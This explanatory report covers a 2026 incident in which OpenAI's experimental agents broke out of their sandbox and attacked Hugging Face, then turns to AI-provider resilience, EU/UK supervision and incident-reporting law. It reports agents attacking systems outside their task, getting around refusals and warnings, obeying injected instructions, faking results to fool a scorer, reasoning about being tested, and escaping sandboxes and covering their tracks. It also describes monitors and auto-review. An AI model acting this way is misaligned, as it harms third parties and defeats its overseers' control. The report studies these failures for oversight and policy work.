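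OpenAI also tried other safeguards on records of the July attack. One was auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve detection of similar behaviour, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue after an alert.

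### Training agents to stop

Providers could rely less on the controls around an agent if the agent stopped when its task turned out to be impossible, but OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for finding a way around the rules.

OpenAI is expanding its use of automated graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. According to OpenAI, these graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach agents to stay within their original permissions when they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive agents.

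If the reward for stopping is too large, agents could give up on honest users' tasks that they might have solved. Suppose an agent earns one point for solving a task, one for correctly reporting that it is broken, and nothing otherwise. The agent estimates a 40% chance that the task is broken, and a 50% chance of solving it if it isn't. Reporting a fault would earn 0.4 points on average, while an honest attempt would earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The agent would do better to stop, even though the task is probably sound. A smaller reward for stopping would make the agent more persistent but give it less reason to stop when it should.

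### Does the training hold in new settings?

OpenAI ran several tests without its usual product safeguards to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack. It built the two tests of refusals and warnings after Astra finished training. In another test, it placed decoy answers in systems outside the assigned task to see whether agents would attack those systems.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
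|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy during the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

In an updated version of the decoy test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to some unfamiliar situations. The 19% rate for warnings shows that it carries over less well to others, although most of the warning cases had low stakes.

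Finding zero failures also doesn't rule out rare ones. If an agent misbehaved once in every 1,000 attempts, a test with 300 attempts would find no failures about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI cautions that the decoy result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

The improvement was smaller in a simulation of ordinary coding work by OpenAI's staff. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

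Training has also made agents harder to hijack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, worked with OpenAI to test how models respond to harmful instructions hidden in material they read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

An outside test by the UK's AISI was less favourable. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When its instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Clear limits take a provider or customer very little effort to set, and here they made such attacks about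 30 times rarer.

Astra often reasons about whether it is being tested, which makes both the good and bad results harder to interpret. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

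## How can customers and regulators reduce dependence on a few providers?

A customer can prepare to work without its AI provider, since it can't control how well that provider resists an attack. It might pay for a second provider, run an open-weight model on its own computers, offer a reduced service without AI or do the work by hand. Regulators can require such plans and also supervise the suppliers. European and British financial regulators now do both, but neither yet supervises OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

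### One bank's choices

In this hypothetical example, a bank's fraud system flags 400 payments an hour. For each one, an agent looks up the customer's history and recommends whether to release or block the payment. The table compares what the bank could do if the agent's provider failed.

| Backup | Extra cost | Quality | Time to switch | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | A second contract, reserved capacity and regular tests | Similar, though some decisions will differ | Minutes, if automatic | Any site, network or gateway that both providers use |
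| Open-weight model on the bank's own computers | Servers and specialist staff | Possibly weaker on difficult cases | Minutes if it is already running, otherwise hours or days | The bank's own power, network and staff |
| Fixed rules without AI | Low | Poor, with predictable mistakes | Almost immediate | The bank's payment system |
| Manual checks | Training and staff time | Good, but slow | Up to a full shift | Enough trained staff with access to the records |

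Switching to a second provider comes closest to maintaining normal service, but only if that provider can take the full load. If the bank handles 400 payments an hour and each uses 60,000 tokens, it needs 400,000 tokens a minute. An account limited to 150,000 tokens a minute, the sample limit in OpenAI's documentation, could handle only 150 of those payments each hour. The bank could discover such a shortfall by moving all its live work to the standby provider for a busy hour, which is a better test than sending a single request. The bank should also give both models the same closed cases and compare their mistakes, because instructions written for one model may work less well with another.

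Some companies avoid a sudden switch by using all their suppliers all the time. The payments company Form3, for example, runs its services across several clouds at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A bank that split its agent's work between two providers would soon notice if it could no longer use one of them. Each provider would still need enough capacity to handle all the work if the other failed.

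If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it doesn't need a model provider's service. But if it rents computers instead, it still depends on a cloud company, and if the system downloads software each time it starts, it depends on whoever supplies that software. To find hidden dependencies like these, the bank can disconnect the system from the internet, restart it and see whether it can still handle 400 payments an hour. The bank also has to supply its own safety filters and monitoring.

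Without AI, the bank could release flagged payments below €200 and have staff check the rest. Suppose 300 of the 400 payments are below that limit, 5% of those are fraudulent, and each fraud costs €100. The rule would then cost €1,500 an hour. If a local model cost €400,000 a year to keep ready, it would have to prevent those losses for about 267 hours a year to pay for itself. Claude's website was down for about 13 hours in the 90 days to early September, or roughly 53 hours a year at that rate, so the rule would be much cheaper for ordinary outages.

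That estimate assumes fraudsters behave as usual. If they learned about the rule, they could send many payments of €199, and an attacker who had caused the outage would know when to start. The bank should therefore test the rule on last month's cases twice, once as they happened and once with the large frauds split into small ones.

The rule leaves 100 payments an hour for people to check. At 12 minutes each, that takes 20 trained staff, whereas checking all 400 would take 80. To test whether its staff could keep up, the bank could withdraw the agent from an ordinary night shift without warning. Testing with experienced volunteers would overstate how well the bank would cope, because the people on duty in a real outage may never have done the job without the agent.

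A hospital has similar choices, but software that follows fixed rules can't safely read a scan, so the hospital has more reason to pay for enough specialists to handle urgent cases without AI.

### Why two contracts may not give two suppliers

A bank that pays for both Claude and Grok may still depend on one company, SpaceX, to host both in Memphis. If even a small share of the two services' downtime has a common cause, one is much less useful as a backup for the other. The bank can also create a common cause itself by connecting to both providers through the same gateway.

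A backup supplier may secretly be using the main one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. If that is true, a customer who kept either company as a backup for Claude could have lost both services at once.

To judge whether two providers are independent, the bank would need to know which companies' data centres handle its requests and which network and security suppliers the providers share. OpenAI's outage on 23 July showed why shared suppliers matter. The bank would also need to know whether each provider could still serve it at the busiest time of day after losing any one site. It would need notice of changes, because leases like the one in Memphis can end within months.

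The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, gives customers some of this information. Contracts with technology suppliers must state where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing the location. However, DORA requires only "the regions or countries", so two providers could both list "the United States" without revealing that they share a building.

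For critical functions, the bank must also consider whether it is buying from "closely connected" suppliers and whether long chains of subcontractors make the service hard to monitor. Two competitors with the same landlord may have no other connection, so a bank could easily overlook the link. The contract must give the bank a right to inspect the supplier, and the bank could use that right to ask more precise questions.

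### What the EU and UK rules require

Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its own operations, whoever supplies the technology. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts. For each critical function, it also needs a tested plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house without disrupting its business.

A bank's plan for leaving a supplier may not work if the supplier's service stops suddenly. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves, but an attack would allow no such period. DORA also requires contingency measures, and the tests described above would show whether they work when the service stops without notice.

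The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider how much disruption its failure would cause, which institutions rely on it, either directly or through another company, and how hard it would be to replace. The authorities used banks' registers to choose the first group, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025, they designated 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The list also includes data centre operators, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

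The authority leading oversight of a designated supplier examines its security, continuity plans and data centres, and how easily customers can leave. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including changes to prevent single points of failure.

A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, a maximum total of about 0.5% of its annual turnover. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face this fine, but regulators can publicise an inadequate explanation for the refusal and, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. If many banks depended on that service, the order could cause serious disruption, so DORA requires regulators to consider this risk and give banks time to move.

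The UK Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties. It designated Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses from 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The rules for critical third parties had existed since January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that they apply only to designated companies. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine.

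The Bank of England and two other regulators can require these companies to assess themselves, test how they would cope with failures and submit to expert reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The oversight covers only services whose failure could threaten the financial system. As under DORA, banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

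### Are AI model providers covered?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list. That may change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A company can apply for designation itself, and the authorities must then decide within six months.

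The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI companies as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

Google is a partial exception, because its designated cloud business also sells access to its Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their clouds. A bank that gets Claude through Amazon therefore has a contract with a supervised company, but a bank that buys directly from Anthropic does not, even if Claude runs on Amazon's computers. It is unclear from the official announcements whether the overseers examine the models as well as the clouds.

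Supervising cloud providers leaves important gaps. A regulator can check whether Amazon's data centres have backup power, but that reveals little about how Anthropic vets new accounts, limits traffic or divides scarce capacity among its customers. Anthropic also uses suppliers such as SpaceX, which is not among the nine companies covered by the UK's rules.

Regulators who supervise providers directly might also miss some of the danger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its research systems while its services for customers kept running. DORA focuses overseers mainly on services that support banks' critical functions, and the UK regime has a similar limit. Overseers might have to show that a research network threatened those services before they could examine it closely.

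### The case for designation, and its costs

Banks already depend heavily on outside technology. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Across the EU, outside suppliers caused about a third of technology failures, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The share in France appears higher, but it includes indirect involvement, so the two aren't directly comparable. Denis Beau of the French central bank said that 60% of serious incidents reported there involved outside suppliers, according to *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026). The EU and French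 figures cover technology suppliers in general and don't show that AI providers are especially unreliable.

Designating an AI provider under financial law would not give a hospital the same protection as a bank, even if both used the same model. Treating the largest AI providers as critical infrastructure could extend minimum standards to all the essential services that depend on them. The case for this is weaker when a provider's customers can easily switch or manage without AI for a few days.

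Supervision also costs money. DORA makes designated companies pay the full cost of their oversight, in proportion to their turnover. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own costs (*Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, Financial News, 2026). Suppliers may pass these fees on to customers. If regulators also pressed providers to keep enough spare computers to survive the loss of a large site, the extra computers would probably cost far more than the fees. The UK government expects to designate only a few companies, which limits the total cost.

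Critics also fear that regulation will entrench the largest companies. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a broader concern that European regulators could increase big companies' influence by relying on their expertise and infrastructure. Official designation might also make a large provider look like the safe choice to a cautious bank.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) reserves direct oversight for suppliers that are already important and hard to replace, and lets overseers press them to make it easier for customers to leave. Its contract rules may burden small competitors more than this oversight does. Any supplier that supports a critical function at a bank, even one not under direct oversight, must accept inspections, test its contingency plans and help with the bank's security tests. A large provider can spread that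 work across thousands of customers, but a new one may have only a few. Standard contracts and shared audits would reduce the disadvantage without exempting small suppliers from scrutiny.

European regulators may also have limited power over American providers, a concern that *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) raises about cloud providers. A designated company from outside the EU must set up a European subsidiary within 12 months if banks are to keep using it. But the overseer can inspect premises abroad, such as a data centre in Memphis, only if the company consents and the local authorities don't object. An agreement signed in January 2026 helps UK and EU regulators coordinate (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), but it doesn't give them access to American sites.

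### Disclosing shared data centres

Regulators could require AI providers to disclose which data centres they share. The main objection is that a public list would help an attacker choose a target, especially if it showed how much of each provider's work depended on each site. Providers also want to keep their contracts secret from competitors.

A bank could learn whether its backup is in the same place as its main provider without knowing where either one is. Each provider could report its sites to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could give every site a code and tell the bank only when two of its providers use the same one. Secrecy protects the biggest sites less, because they are hard to hide and some leases are already public.

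This arrangement would still create a confidential register that attackers would want to steal. It could also become outdated quickly, because providers constantly move work between sites. Reporting the largest share of work that each site had handled over the past three months would be more useful than a snapshot. DORA already lets overseers demand contracts and subcontractor details from designated companies, so much of this would need no new law once AI providers were designated.

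### Practising a failure together

Individual tests can make a group of banks look better prepared than it is. Suppose ten banks share a standby provider with spare capacity for four of them. If each bank tests its backup on a different day, all ten tests succeed. But when the main provider fails, all ten banks move at once, and the standby can handle only 40% of their work.

Existing rules cover parts of a joint exercise. DORA obliges suppliers of critical functions to take part in a bank's simulated attacks, and UK regulators can require designated suppliers to test failure scenarios. Neither requirement ensures that rival model providers and their customers will practise together for the loss of a shared site.

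A live test of switching providers could itself cause an outage, and hospitals or other customers on the same machines could lose service too. Regulators could first add up how many tokens a minute each bank would need from its standby provider and compare the total with the capacity available at busy times. This would take little work and would expose the shortage in the example before anyone moved traffic. A live test could follow at a quiet hour, with a few banks switching first and the rest joining only while the standby provider still had spare capacity.

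## Who must be told when an AI provider is attacked or fails?

A company whose AI agents break into its own research systems may not have to tell a government, and usually doesn't have to tell the public. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most reporting rules depend on how much harm an incident causes or which industry the company is in.

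### The rules in December 2026

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does. The code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report.

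NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, works through national laws. It covers listed industries, including cloud services and data centres, but does not list AI model providers.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident the same way but sets a shorter deadline for reporting one. Its reporting duties start on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

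The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Companies do not have to report incidents under it until a final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes effect. A narrower rule from US bank regulators has applied since 2022.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
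| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Not normally |
| EU code of practice (in force, voluntary) | Companies that signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | As above | Not normally |
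| NIS2 (in force through national laws) | Larger companies in listed industries | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month | National authority or response team | If the authority decides it should |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only through anonymised annual totals, from 2027 |
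| US bank rule (in force) | Banks and their service providers | Serious disruption of a bank, or of a service it uses for four hours or more | 36 hours for banks, "as soon as possible" for suppliers | Banks tell their regulator, and suppliers tell the bank | No |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers covered by a definition like SB 53's, if the model has a link to New York | As SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | New York's Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only through anonymised annual totals, from 2028 |
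| CIRCIA (once its final rule takes effect) | Covered companies in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Not normally |

An AI provider's customers can also have a duty to report. Under DORA, an EU bank must normally report a major technology incident to its supervisor within 24 hours of noticing it, even if an AI provider caused it. A regulator might therefore hear about an AI outage from a bank before it hears from the provider.

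### How the rules apply to two cases

In the first case, agents compromise their developer's research systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In the second, several AI services fail on the same morning and nobody outside the companies knows why.

| Rule | Agents compromise research systems | Several services fail |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if serious harm follows | Nothing due, unless the outage causes one of the listed harms |
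| EU code of practice | Arguably applies | Nothing due, with the same exception |
| NIS2 | Arguably applies, if the developer counts as a cloud company | Clearly applies to a covered cloud company after a long enough outage, and arguably to a model provider |
| SB 53 | Arguably applies, though state officials thought otherwise in July's case | Nothing due |
| US bank rule | Nothing due | Applies only to long disruptions |
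| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As SB 53 | Nothing due |
| CIRCIA, once in effect | Arguably applies | Applies only if someone caused the failure without authority |

No rule clearly applies to the first case. Three of SB 53's four triggers require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the July attack.

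The fourth trigger is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it describes it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That test, ExploitGym, is meant to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. Some agents faked results to fool a scorer they believed would check their work, so a lawyer could argue that the trigger applied. The argument is weaker because the agents rarely tried to hide from people.

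State officials disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

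The EU code is a better fit because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies should report. The main doubt is whether it covers a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, since the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market. The argument for a report is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in July.

A report could still have come too late to help. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found signs that someone had administrator control of the package server. If every rule had applied and every deadline had been counted from that day, the NIS2 early warning would have been due on 6 July, a RAISE Act report on 8 July and a report under the EU code on 10 July, all before agents first ran code on a Hugging Face machine on 11 July. The SB 53 report would have been due on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

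SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could reveal weak containment before anything goes wrong, if the company has recognised the weakness. The public can't request these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

The second case is harder for rules that cover only attacks, because a company that doesn't know why its service failed can't tell whether CIRCIA would require a report. NIS2 covers accidents too, and a company must say in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious cause.

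An EU regulation under NIS2 requires cloud companies to report when a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. They must also report when it is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. Claude's partial outage on 3 September lasted nearly three hours and Grok's lasted longer, so both could have passed these thresholds. But NIS2 defines a cloud service as remote access to a shared pool of computing resources, which describes a rented server better than a chatbot.

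The US bank rule probably wouldn't have required any notice that day, because all three services recovered within four hours. OpenAI's outage on 23 July lasted nearly seven hours, long enough to meet the rule's threshold, but the rule would have applied only if OpenAI counted as a bank's service provider.

The companies could therefore decide how much to explain in September, and the public still doesn't know whether Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. A confidential report listing each failed site would let a regulator find out.

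### What faster sharing might have changed in July

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated part of the same attack, unaware of the connection until it emerged on 20 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The companies' first public accounts also differed, and each was incomplete. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later technical report includes both the credentials and the dataset.

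Hugging Face had a clue that could have connected the two investigations sooner. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents used, but doesn't say when. If Hugging Face already had the server's name when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, sharing it could have allowed OpenAI to stop its tests two days before agents broke into OpenAI's research cluster. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, so OpenAI would have benefited most.

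The claim that sharing could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face is much more speculative. OpenAI told JFrog about the package server's flaw on 6 July, but there is no sign that OpenAI expected Hugging Face to be a target. Its records did show one warning sign, which was that agents had used exposed Hugging Face logins in May. If OpenAI had noticed this and told Hugging Face, the company might have searched its public datasets for other logins and found the 14 that agents used in July. It might instead have treated the message as routine, since people often expose credentials by accident.

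A single agency that received technical details from both companies could have matched them even if neither company suspected the other. But OpenAI would have had to file a report before it understood what had happened. Reporting also can't replace a good response inside OpenAI, where staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

### Who investigates the causes?

Under reporting rules, a government learns that something happened, but rarely why an agent behaved as it did. In July, METR called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

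An investigation would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

METR says investigators would need to interview staff, read complete records of the agents' work and run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need to search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they could retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour changed. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

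The METR and Redwood Research investigation covered much of the first part but left out the models' training and OpenAI's own decisions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about "OpenAI's organizational failures".

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping sandboxes, inventing results or covering their tracks. METR used confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

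Some companies have since given outsiders continuing access, so an assessor may already be working inside the company when an incident happens. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

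Such access can change an assessor's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas an AI company that invites assessors in can decide not to renew their access.

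### Federal commitments and bills

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might find an incident that staff had missed or played down, but other companies would benefit only if someone told them about it.

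Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their stricter reporting duties.

One of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could learn of an incident even if the company had decided it didn't have to report it. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would give companies a stronger reason to contain their agents, but also to say little after a failure.

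### What public records contain

Since governments keep most reports confidential, the public depends on company statements, news stories and databases built from them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with two entries for the outages of 3 September.

The first, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, labels the event an incident and gives no cause. It lists Gemini among the services that failed and reports that the companies confirmed the disruptions, although Google announced no outage. The second, OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide*, dates the event to 3 June 2024 and mentions a possible link to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its other details match the September 2026 outages, including the failure of Grok and the disruption at the coding tool Cursor.

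The wrong date is easy to believe because ChatGPT and Claude did both fail on the morning of 4 June 2024. A researcher who counted entries without checking them would count one event twice, and could put one of the entries in the wrong year. That would distort any estimate of how often AI services fail together.

Both entries contain text marked as AI-generated, and the monitor carries a warning not to present its contents as the official views of the OECD. The monitor is useful for finding news reports about an event, but its summaries are not reliable evidence of what happened. A better record would merge duplicates, link each claim to its source and separate what a company has confirmed from what others suspect.

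Even an accurate database built from news reports would miss incidents that companies keep private. METR's 44 cases came largely from confidential material, and KQED notes that nobody in government can say how many similar cases companies have chosen not to disclose.

California's first annual report, due in 2027, may not fill this gap because it will contain only anonymised totals of critical safety incidents. Those totals could exclude the July attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026, if officials maintain that it did not qualify.

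### The case against wide reporting

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. After OpenAI's disclosure, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California had served its own subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

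California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In OpenAI's technical report, however, an alert from its own monitoring tool on 19 July started the inquiry. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

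Other companies may conclude that silence is safer, particularly because the penalties are small. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* will let the state seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 18 minutes at its April 2026 rate of revenue.

But withholding information can also lead to legal trouble. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. The complaint's title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so a company can be sued over an incident it had no duty to report.

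Lawmakers can protect a company's incident report without excusing the company's conduct. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability, and CIRCIA limits the use of reports as evidence in court. A state could still sue over facts it learned from other sources. This protection seems worth giving to early reports because companies must write them before they know what happened.

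Broad rules could also produce more reports than anyone could read. If a company ran a million tasks a day and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour as often as OpenAI's did for Astra in simulated coding work, the company would have to report about 630 cases a day. Most would probably involve no harm outside the task, and a case like the one in July could be overlooked.

A reporting threshold based on what an agent did would limit the number of reports without waiting for someone to get hurt. Companies could report each case in which an agent gains administrator access that nobody gave it or enters another organisation's systems, and send monthly totals for the rest. OpenAI would then have had to report on the package server in early July. But a company may not notice such access, just as OpenAI didn't notice when agents regained control of the server on 13 July.

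A detailed report can help an attacker if others still use the vulnerable software. OpenAI dealt with this by telling JFrog privately on 6 July and publishing its technical report in late August. Reporting laws can likewise require a short confidential notice first and a public account once a fix is available. The agency also has to protect the reports it holds, because a collection of AI companies' unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to attackers.
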